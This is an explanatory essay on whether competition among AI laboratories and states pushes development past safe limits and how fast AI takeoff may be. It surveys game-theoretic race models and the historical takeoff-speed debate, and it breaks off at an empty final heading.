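# Whether competition and politics push AI development past its consequences, and how fast progress will run

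## The two questions and the terms they need

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. They compete for customers, staff and investment. Governments also compete, above all those of the United States and China. Two disputes surround this rivalry. One is whether it makes AI development faster and less careful than the people involved would choose after deliberation. The other is how quickly AI will improve as it reaches and passes human ability, and so how long everyone else will have to adjust.

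Suppose a laboratory's safety staff think its next model needs six more months of testing, but a rival has a comparable model ready to release. If the laboratory waits, it may find a fault that would have hurt people, but it may also lose customers, engineers and its next round of funding. If it releases now, it keeps its competitive position but risks releasing a model with such a fault.

### Three claims about incentives

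People who say that this situation makes AI development reckless can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest claim is that developers do not bear the full cost of the harm they risk. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a faulty car brake, which endangers pedestrians who never bought the car. Courts can make the manufacturer pay for some of that harm, but a company can pay only what it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. Askell and colleagues, who all worked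 at OpenAI at the time, add that some harms, such as less trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company, and that future generations cannot sue. Even without competitors, a developer would have the same reason to skimp on safety.

A stronger claim is that competition pushes precautions below the level that developers themselves prefer. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. They finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products. This is a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its precautions because its rivals might lower theirs. It is also a collective action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and the result is worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Such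 problems are not always bad for the public. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem, but it benefits shoppers. Competition harms the public when it leads companies to cut protections for outsiders.

The argument depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage may be small. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper's best explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for them. Some people instead expect a race to the top in AI, in which safer practice wins a company staff, customers or reputation and its rivals copy it. Customers can drive such a race only if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe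 one, and most cannot.

The strongest claim is that no single developer or state can slow down without losing its place. This is a good reason to keep going only if the rival would carry on regardless, the lost ground would be hard to recover, and losing it would be worse than the danger avoided. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race or pause. Racing is the only stable outcome when both states fear the rival's lead more than a catastrophe, which happens most easily when they are closely matched. If the states consider losing control of the technology bad enough, both pause without any agreement. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The claim is therefore true for some inputs and false for others, and the inputs are uncertain. The model assigns racing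 a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys whose answers vary widely.

### Two games

Whether a promise from the rival would help depends on which of two games the laboratory is playing. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the laboratory and the second is its value to the rival. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each side is to release early while the other waits.

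| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival finishes testing | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory finishes testing** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Laboratory releases early** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the rival finishes its tests, the laboratory gets 5 by releasing early and 4 by waiting. If the rival releases early, the laboratory gets 3 by doing the same and 0 by waiting. The laboratory therefore gets more by releasing early in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early and get 3, when they would each have got 4 if both had waited.

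A stag hunt is named after a fable in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The numbers here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) and differ from the table above only in that releasing early against a patient rival brings 3 instead of 5. The payoff could be lower if the laboratory fears a serious accident more than it values a head start.

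| Stag hunt | Rival finishes testing | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory finishes testing** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Laboratory releases early** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each side now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is patient or hasty. Mutual patience and mutual haste are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone.

Let *p* be the laboratory's estimate of the probability that the rival will finish its tests. In the stag hunt, waiting is worth 4*p* on average and releasing is worth 3, so the laboratory should wait if *p* is above three quarters. Assurance about the rival (an inspection, a shared test result, a record of kept promises) can raise *p* above that threshold. At even odds the laboratory would still release, so two parties who both want the better outcome can fail to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting is again worth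 4*p*, but releasing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, which is larger for every possible *p*. Even if the laboratory is certain that the rival will wait, it gets 5 by releasing and only 4 by waiting.

Changing the payoffs helps in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine worth 2 on anyone who releases early. The 5 becomes 3, and the 3 for mutual haste becomes 1. The game is now a stag hunt, and an easier one than the stag hunt above, since the laboratory should wait as soon as *p* passes one half. With a fine worth more than 3, waiting is best whatever the rival does.

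People in the AI debate often misname the game that rival developers are playing. In September 2026, the heads of rival laboratories called for a slowdown. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, described their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit it. But if that assurance would be enough to make both slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

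Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same is true of states. They say that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also think that a race for it risks war and loss of control, and should therefore prefer mutual restraint. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it races to avoid the larger risk. If it came to believe that the Chinese risk was below 10%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop. But this comparison leaves out any gain from winning, and a large enough gain would restore the prisoner's dilemma's temptation to race.

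The payoffs can also change. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster is possible whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is stable but the paper's strategy of mutual restraint is not. In a middle range both are stable, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, restraint is still stable but racing no longer is. The firms in this model don't care about the public; they restrain themselves because a disaster would end their own profits.

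### Superintelligence, self-improvement and takeoff

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Definitions vary slightly. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, refer to economically relevant domains, and they note that no definition is generally accepted.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes research on training data and on the division of labour among many AI agents, as well as on code. Usage varies widely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work and where the gains soon fade. Others reserve it for full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticise this inconsistency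 and distinguish several ideas that are often confused. A feedback loop exists in almost any technology; computers, for example, help to design computers. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost. Progress is self-sustaining when it speeds up without extra people or chips.

Automation does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the percentage rate of progress rises if a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the flow of further gains by more than 1%, counting both the direct effect and the help from more capable AI. If the figure were 0.7%, the rate would fall over time, even in a laboratory with no human researchers. "Intelligence explosion" ordinarily means a period when recursive self-improvement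 sharply speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase more strictly, for a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from modest to enormous economic effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a scale for each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% for the world economy in normal times, so two people can agree on a forecast and disagree about whether to call it slow. The two scales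 can also give different results if AI improves quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly outside them. Outsiders will then see little of the progress until the laboratories decide to release it.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes a fast takeoff from a discontinuous one, in which progress exceeds what past trends would have suggested, and from a concentrated one, in which a single actor ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. A takeoff could be very fast and still follow past trends, with several laboratories at similar levels. Of the three properties, concentration matters most to a laboratory deciding whether to race.

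### How the questions meet

How far a laboratory falls behind by spending six months on testing depends on how fast the field is moving. If the best models double in capability every year, on whatever scale matters to customers, a rival that keeps working gains a factor of about 1.4 in that time. If they double every two months, it gains a factor of eight. (This assumes that the waiting laboratory makes no progress, though it would make some.) Faster progress therefore gives a laboratory more reason to skip the testing. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. It would also speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to respond.

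Fast progress also weakens some of the usual remedies. Companies that compete repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, which makes cooperation easier. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress makes the competition more like a single round, and that courts and regulators may be too slow to catch up.

Competition can also speed up progress. A laboratory that fears being overtaken, even mistakenly, has reason to spend more on chips, cut the time between models and hand more of its research to AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that superintelligence might arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt, but think that the mere possibility of a sudden, decisive lead could set off an arms race.

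Faster progress does not always favour racing, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can push firms towards restraint if it makes a shared disaster look more likely. This effect is weaker when laboratories hide their best models, because a firm can then build a longer lead before its rival reacts. A gradual takeoff would not clear developers of neglect either, since collective action problems such as pollution can arise without explosive progress.

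### What would count as evidence

Laboratories and governments say a great deal about their own motives, but they can do so without giving up much. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of those motives.

If a developer drops a safeguard it had promised, that is some evidence of neglect. The evidence is stronger if the change follows a rival's release, and weaker if the developer can show that the safeguard did not work. A delay counts more in the developer's favour the more it gave up by waiting. A developer gives up little by holding back a model when no competitor is close or when there are too few chips to run it.

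A laboratory that wants to be more cautious than competition allows should welcome a rule that holds its rivals to the same standard. If it lobbies against such a rule, it more likely prefers the lower standard and is content to let others bear the risk. Support for a rule is harder to interpret, since an established company may also want the rule to keep newcomers out. A similar test for governments is whether they still hold back from regulating at home when a foreign rival would agree to the same limits.

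The most direct way to distinguish competition from a simple externality is to compare how developers behave with and without a close rival. A developer that merely does not bear the harm it causes will be careless in both cases, while one under competitive pressure will be more careful when it is well ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a player's general taste for risk made a significant difference. In further analysis, players chose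 unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so. When both had just played safe, being ahead made a player less likely to choose unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant only in the analyses that accounted for first-round choices. The setback also affected only the player, so the game did not include harm to bystanders. The results modestly support the idea that people cut corners because others do, but they come from people playing a game with no company at stake.

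Cases in which a laboratory slowed down alone are useful for testing the claim that nobody can. The claim is too strong as it stands if a laboratory held a model back for months and kept its customers and staff, but it gains weight if the laboratory lost them for good while its rivals pressed on. Where no one has tried, the main testimony comes from executives, who have their own reasons for saying that slowing down alone is impossible.

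## 1965 to 2018: the first arguments about how fast machine intelligence would grow

Long before any frontier laboratory existed, people argued about how fast machine intelligence would grow. They had no capable AI to measure, so they worked from definitions, analogies and economic history. Later forecasters had most of the same disagreements.

### Good and Vinge

The basic argument comes from a statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned as follows:

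1. People build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, so an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

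The third step follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth doesn't, because it depends on how large each improvement is. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated Good's argument formally in *The Singularity* (2010), calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Suppose instead that the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

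The fourth step also leaves out how long each generation takes to build. If each one takes a year and is 10% better than the last, ability doubles in a little over seven years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. A machine that outperforms any one person may still be slower at research than the thousands of people who built it.

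Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and filled the gap about time by assuming that each round of improvement would probably take less time than the last. His main support was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can imagine the result and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would outpace people as people had outpaced animals. The analogy is a better reason to expect one large change of pace when a new kind of mind appears than to expect a long series of ever-quicker changes.

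Vinge extrapolated from computer hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The hardware estimate was itself uncertain. At a 1992 workshop he described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. Vinge also said his prediction would look weaker if chip performance levelled off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complex hardware. Chips kept improving, although by the mid-2010s the time between Intel's chip generations had grown from two years to about two and a half.

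Vinge also connected speed to rivalry. He argued that even if every government feared the result, automation's economic and military advantages were so large that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He expected the same pressure to defeat safety rules built into the machines, since machines with strict rules would be less able than unrestricted ones. In effect he assumed that everyone was in a prisoner's dilemma, although governments that feared the outcome enough would be in a stag hunt.

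### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is their word for an AI very quickly improving its own abilities.) Both expected machine intelligence to change the world profoundly, but they disagreed about whether one project could leave everyone else behind.

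Muehlhauser, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario that Hanson doubted. In this scenario, a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture. The team and its AI then quickly find several related innovations. Soon this one system is better at key tasks, such as innovation or theft, than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AIs. Yudkowsky thought something like this was likely.

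His main evidence was human evolution. In the post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he suggested that our ancestors' skill at modelling others improved their models of themselves, which helped make language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He admitted that fossils don't show the order of these events, but he argued that each gain made the next more likely, and that the cascade never started in chimpanzees. An AI might have an advantage no ape or human ever had, because it could read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies.

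In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argued that systems with many interacting parts tend to improve smoothly, and that the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly. Growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds growth up. On this view, an AI project would get most of its improvements from others, as firms do now, and its rivals would soon have whatever it invented. Hanson also asked why earlier tools that help people build better tools had not led to runaway improvement. His example was computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart's plan for a set of software tools that would rapidly improve itself.

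Hanson also interpreted human evolution differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that recorded his views, he thinks language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain rather than a new architecture. He said he could change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

Neither human evolution nor the growth of world output fits the question well. Human evolution is a single case, and natural selection did not optimize for engineering ability. World output grows smoothly partly because it averages over millions of firms, so its growth can stay smooth while one firm leaps ahead. If smoothness comes from having many parts, as Hanson argued, then a single AI project should progress less smoothly than the economy.

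### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned these intuitions into an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom used the equation to ask how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. He thought it would probably take between minutes and years (a fast or moderate takeoff on his scale), but did not rule out a slow takeoff of decades or centuries.

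*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that the equation is true by definition. A forecast therefore depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise first when human-level AI attracted money and researchers. He expected it to rise again when the project reached crossover, his term for the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement.

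Crossover is hard to reach. In the guide's hypothetical example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. Google's products would have to do a large part of its employees' work before the feedback mattered much.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance varied by route. It is high for whole organisations, since enormous effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. For AI it might be low, because one missing insight could make everything else work, a project could buy more hardware, or a machine that had just learned to read could absorb the internet's contents.

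Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens if recalcitrance stays flat and if it rises. A simplified version shows how much the result depends on recalcitrance. Let *I* be the system's capability, starting at 1, with time measured in years. Suppose the AI does all the research, so optimization power also equals *I*.

| Recalcitrance | Growth per year | Capability after 5 years | After 10 years |
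|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, always 1 | *I* | 148 | 22,026 |
| Rises with the square root of *I* | √*I* | 12 | 36 |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 1 | 6 | 11 |

If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially and doubles about every eight months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the AI gets better at research exactly as fast as research gets harder, so it gains one unit of capability a year. That is a 100% improvement in the first year but only 10% in the tenth. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability, the equation gives infinite capability after one year.

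Constant recalcitrance does not guarantee a quick takeoff either. If it stayed at 100 instead of 1, growth would still be exponential, but each doubling would take 69 years. Bostrom's argument therefore needed numbers for both the shape of the curve and the length of the takeoff. From 2023 onward, forecasters tried to estimate how quickly research gets harder, using the returns to research, *r*.

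Benthall wrongly says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom expected it for public health, drugs and several other ways of raising intelligence. But his argument about AI requires that recalcitrance not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, and the guide lists this among his unstated assumptions.

Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must eventually rise, using prediction as an example. A system can predict better by calculating more exactly, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. A calculation can't be more than perfectly exact, and hardware limits its speed. Benthall thinks a system has no intelligent way to improve the assumptions it holds before it sees any data, and the data must come from the outside world. These limits are real, but the argument doesn't establish how far above human ability they lie, and a system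 could pass every human expert long before reaching them.

The guide also questions whether extra money and attention would speed up research as much as Bostrom supposed. It compares public funding for renewable energy, which jumped after the 1979 oil crisis, with measures of progress in those technologies and finds surprisingly little relationship. One industry is limited evidence, but it shows that spending is a poor proxy for optimization power. Thorstad (2022) argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth and do not overcome the reasons for doubt.

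### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* shifted the argument from intelligence, which had no agreed scale, to world output. It defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

Christiano reasoned that a slightly weaker AI would come before an incredibly powerful one and would already transform the economy. He expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily because developers try to make it useful. He thought chimpanzees were a poor guide to AI progress because evolution had never selected them for usefulness.

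Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be much faster than any growth in economic history. In an earlier post, *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano used estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long world output took to double. The first eight doublings after the year 0 took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The fastest, which ended in 1975, took growth of less than 5% a year, while doubling in four years takes 19%. Christiano sketched a future in which output doubled between 2035 and 2040, again by 2042 and again by 2043. Output would grow eightfold in eight years, and the takeoff would still be slow by his test.

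He inferred from the long record that growth would probably accelerate again. A commenter replied that growth had peaked at about 6% a year in the 1960s and had since fallen to about 3.5%, even though the economy had doubled three times over that period, which in earlier history had always brought faster growth. This is a fair objection to extrapolating the trend, but even at 6% growth, output takes 12 years to double.

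The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI could also fail the test. If AI produces 0.25 in a world economy of 100, and its output quadruples every year while everything else grows by 3%, the total reaches about 176 after four years and about 372 after five. Total output does not double in the first four years but more than doubles in the fifth, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's growth rate never changed. AI was at first too small a part of the economy for its trend to be visible in total output.

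Yudkowsky objected to the reasoning as well as the measure. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argued that an AI with 95% of the right design may have almost none of the effect of the complete design. He noted that the Wright brothers' earlier machines did not fly 80% as well as the one that worked, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. He added that institutions can also keep gradual improvements from having much effect. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, a faster design method hardly speeds up vaccination. He therefore expected world output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to bypass such obstacles abruptly ended the world.

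Evolution doesn't settle this. It shows that small changes to a brain can have very broad effects, but not whether AI developers will find many profitable systems before they find changes of that kind. Christiano was not certain either, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%. He wrote in the essay that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared in advance.

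### What happened later

Good wrongly thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. He was closer on the design, expecting it to use vast artificial neural circuitry and extensive parallel computation, as modern frontier models do. The missed date does not refute his argument, which was about what would happen once such a machine existed.

The structure of the industry looks more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. Several large companies train frontier models, and no small team has used one insight to overtake the rest of the world. But Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites this as a reason to think Hanson's position is less relevant than it was in 2008.

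AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, gave Yudkowsky better support. He notes that it added little to existing techniques yet broke the previous trend in how well computers played Go. This is the kind of lumpy innovation Hanson had asked for, though in a single board game. Deep learning also became general sooner than Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that it would. The gains came largely from training bigger networks on more data, rather than from an AI rewriting its own code. This fits his expectation of fast progress better than his account of what would cause it.

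As one source of low recalcitrance, Bostrom had imagined a human-level machine suddenly gaining access to everything on the internet. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why a machine that could read so quickly would not have read most of it earlier, while it was less capable. Developers did train language models on huge amounts of internet text well before the models approached human ability, so the gain was spread over years and was no longer available for a sudden jump.

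World output has not doubled in any four-year period, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. Ordinary growth while AI is weak is little evidence for either forecast over the other, because both men expected it. The more capable AI becomes without a visible change in growth, the better Yudkowsky's forecast looks, although slow adoption could produce the same pattern. The test is also of limited use as a warning, since if Yudkowsky is right, the result will come too late to act on.

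## 2013 onward: formal models of a race to build AI

Vinge assumed in 1993 that no government could risk holding back while others built machine intelligence. Later researchers replaced that assumption with models of how much safety a competitor gives up, depending on the prize, the size of its lead and how much it minds losing. These models show when a competitor would gain from cutting corners on safety, but they can't show that anyone is doing so. Their results conflict on some of the conditions that matter most for policy.

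### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that many later ones extend or criticise. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster.

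A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by ∆. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the runner-up will overtake it.

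1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − ∆.
2. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − ∆, since that is the chance that the runner-up's AI works.
3. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success.
4. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − ∆ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > ∆/*e*.

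The leader chooses *s* = ∆/*e*, or 1 if ∆/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.2, giving an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, its safety is 0.5. The runner-up would then have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3 to win, making winning worth just under 0.3. Losing is worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up and losing only 0.36, so the runner-up would overtake.

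In this model, the leading team always wins the race, but the danger of its AI depends on how much its rivals threaten its lead. A team with no rival would choose complete safety, because the model assumes a disaster would be as bad for the winner as for anyone else. All the danger therefore comes from competition, since the model leaves out the temptation for even a lone company to skimp on safety when others would bear much of the harm.

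Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. The danger also depends on how much teams differ in capability, which the model sets at random for each team between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and skimping on precautions gains a team little. When µ is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions, because skimping is the only way to get ahead.

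### What the teams know about each other

The paper's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
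| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When two teams with enmity 1 don't know how their capabilities compare, both choose complete safety. The gap between them could be anything up to 2, so a small cut in safety is unlikely to change who wins and isn't worth the risk. If they know each other's capabilities, the lead is less than 1 three times out of four, which is too small for the leader to be completely safe. In the remaining cases, the knowledge doesn't make them any safer, because they would have been completely safe without it.

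When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. This is usually safer than making every team's capability public, but not always. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ of 0.5, the risk is 78% when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace Armstrong and colleagues' finding that publicity is dangerous to an extreme assumption that the tiniest lead in score guarantees victory. In their own two-player model, a higher score only makes victory more likely. Publishing capabilities then makes players relax if they turn out to be far apart and cut corners if they turn out to be close. When small leads are nearly decisive, the corner-cutting matters more and publicity is still dangerous. When luck plays a larger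 part, publicity is often safer. AI progress depends on chance discoveries as well as on money and talent, so the model seems more realistic when luck plays a larger part.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the losers' systems contribute to the danger, the riskier the race becomes, because players that are behind take more risks and everyone relies partly on others' precautions.

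The models also differ in timing. In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what they learn later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other continuously, and secrecy weakens restraint. The effect of disclosure also depends on what it reveals. An inspector who confirms that a rival has paused gives players in a stag hunt the assurance they need, while a published test score shows how close the rival is, which could start a sprint. In practice, one inspection may reveal both what a rival is doing and how close it is.

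### Whether more competitors make it worse

In the table above, going from two teams to five always raises the risk. The exception in the 2013 paper is a race with private information where skill matters a lot. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the same increase in teams lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a University of Chicago model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then comes sooner and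 is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. The firms still race above that number. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, a safe win is worth 6 to a firm, and a catastrophe is worth −10. Building AGI is then worth −2 to the firm on average, while letting a rival build it is worth −5. A chief executive in this position could sincerely warn that the technology is too dangerous and still spend billions on it.

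The paper tests four kinds of policy, and finds that each can help in some circumstances:

- Consolidation leaves fewer firms, so each puts less of its budget into speed.
- Limits on computing power or other resources always delay AGI, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so a limit may backfire.
- A firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.
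- A cautious public project can offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of the same economists, has the opposite result for the number of competitors. In its model, the risk depends only on the least careful player. Anyone more careful than that gives up some chance of winning without making the world safer, so all players end up equally reckless. With more players, a small extra risk is less likely to change who wins, so two rivals are the worst case. But by Polborn's formula, adding a third player makes things worse if the difference between winning and losing matters more to players than the difference between losing and suffering a catastrophe.

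Whether fewer laboratories would be safer therefore depends on whether dangers add up across laboratories or come from the most dangerous one, and on what happens to the resources of a laboratory that leaves the race.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

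Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the racing laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The model adds a comparison with the common rule, which requires drastic cuts. Halving the share of computing power spent on capability research delays the end of the period by only about four months, partly because total computing power doubles every six months in the model. Under Gan's formula, the laboratories would have to cut that share from 50% to less than 0.1% to extend the period to 69 months, nearly halting that research.

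Gan is less hopeful than the Chicago economists about restraint by one laboratory. If one laboratory alone adopts the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A more unusual suggestion is for every laboratory to publish its capability research immediately, so that nobody can get ahead and there is no reason to race. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it also gives the findings to foreign rivals.

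### Two countries and a shared catastrophe

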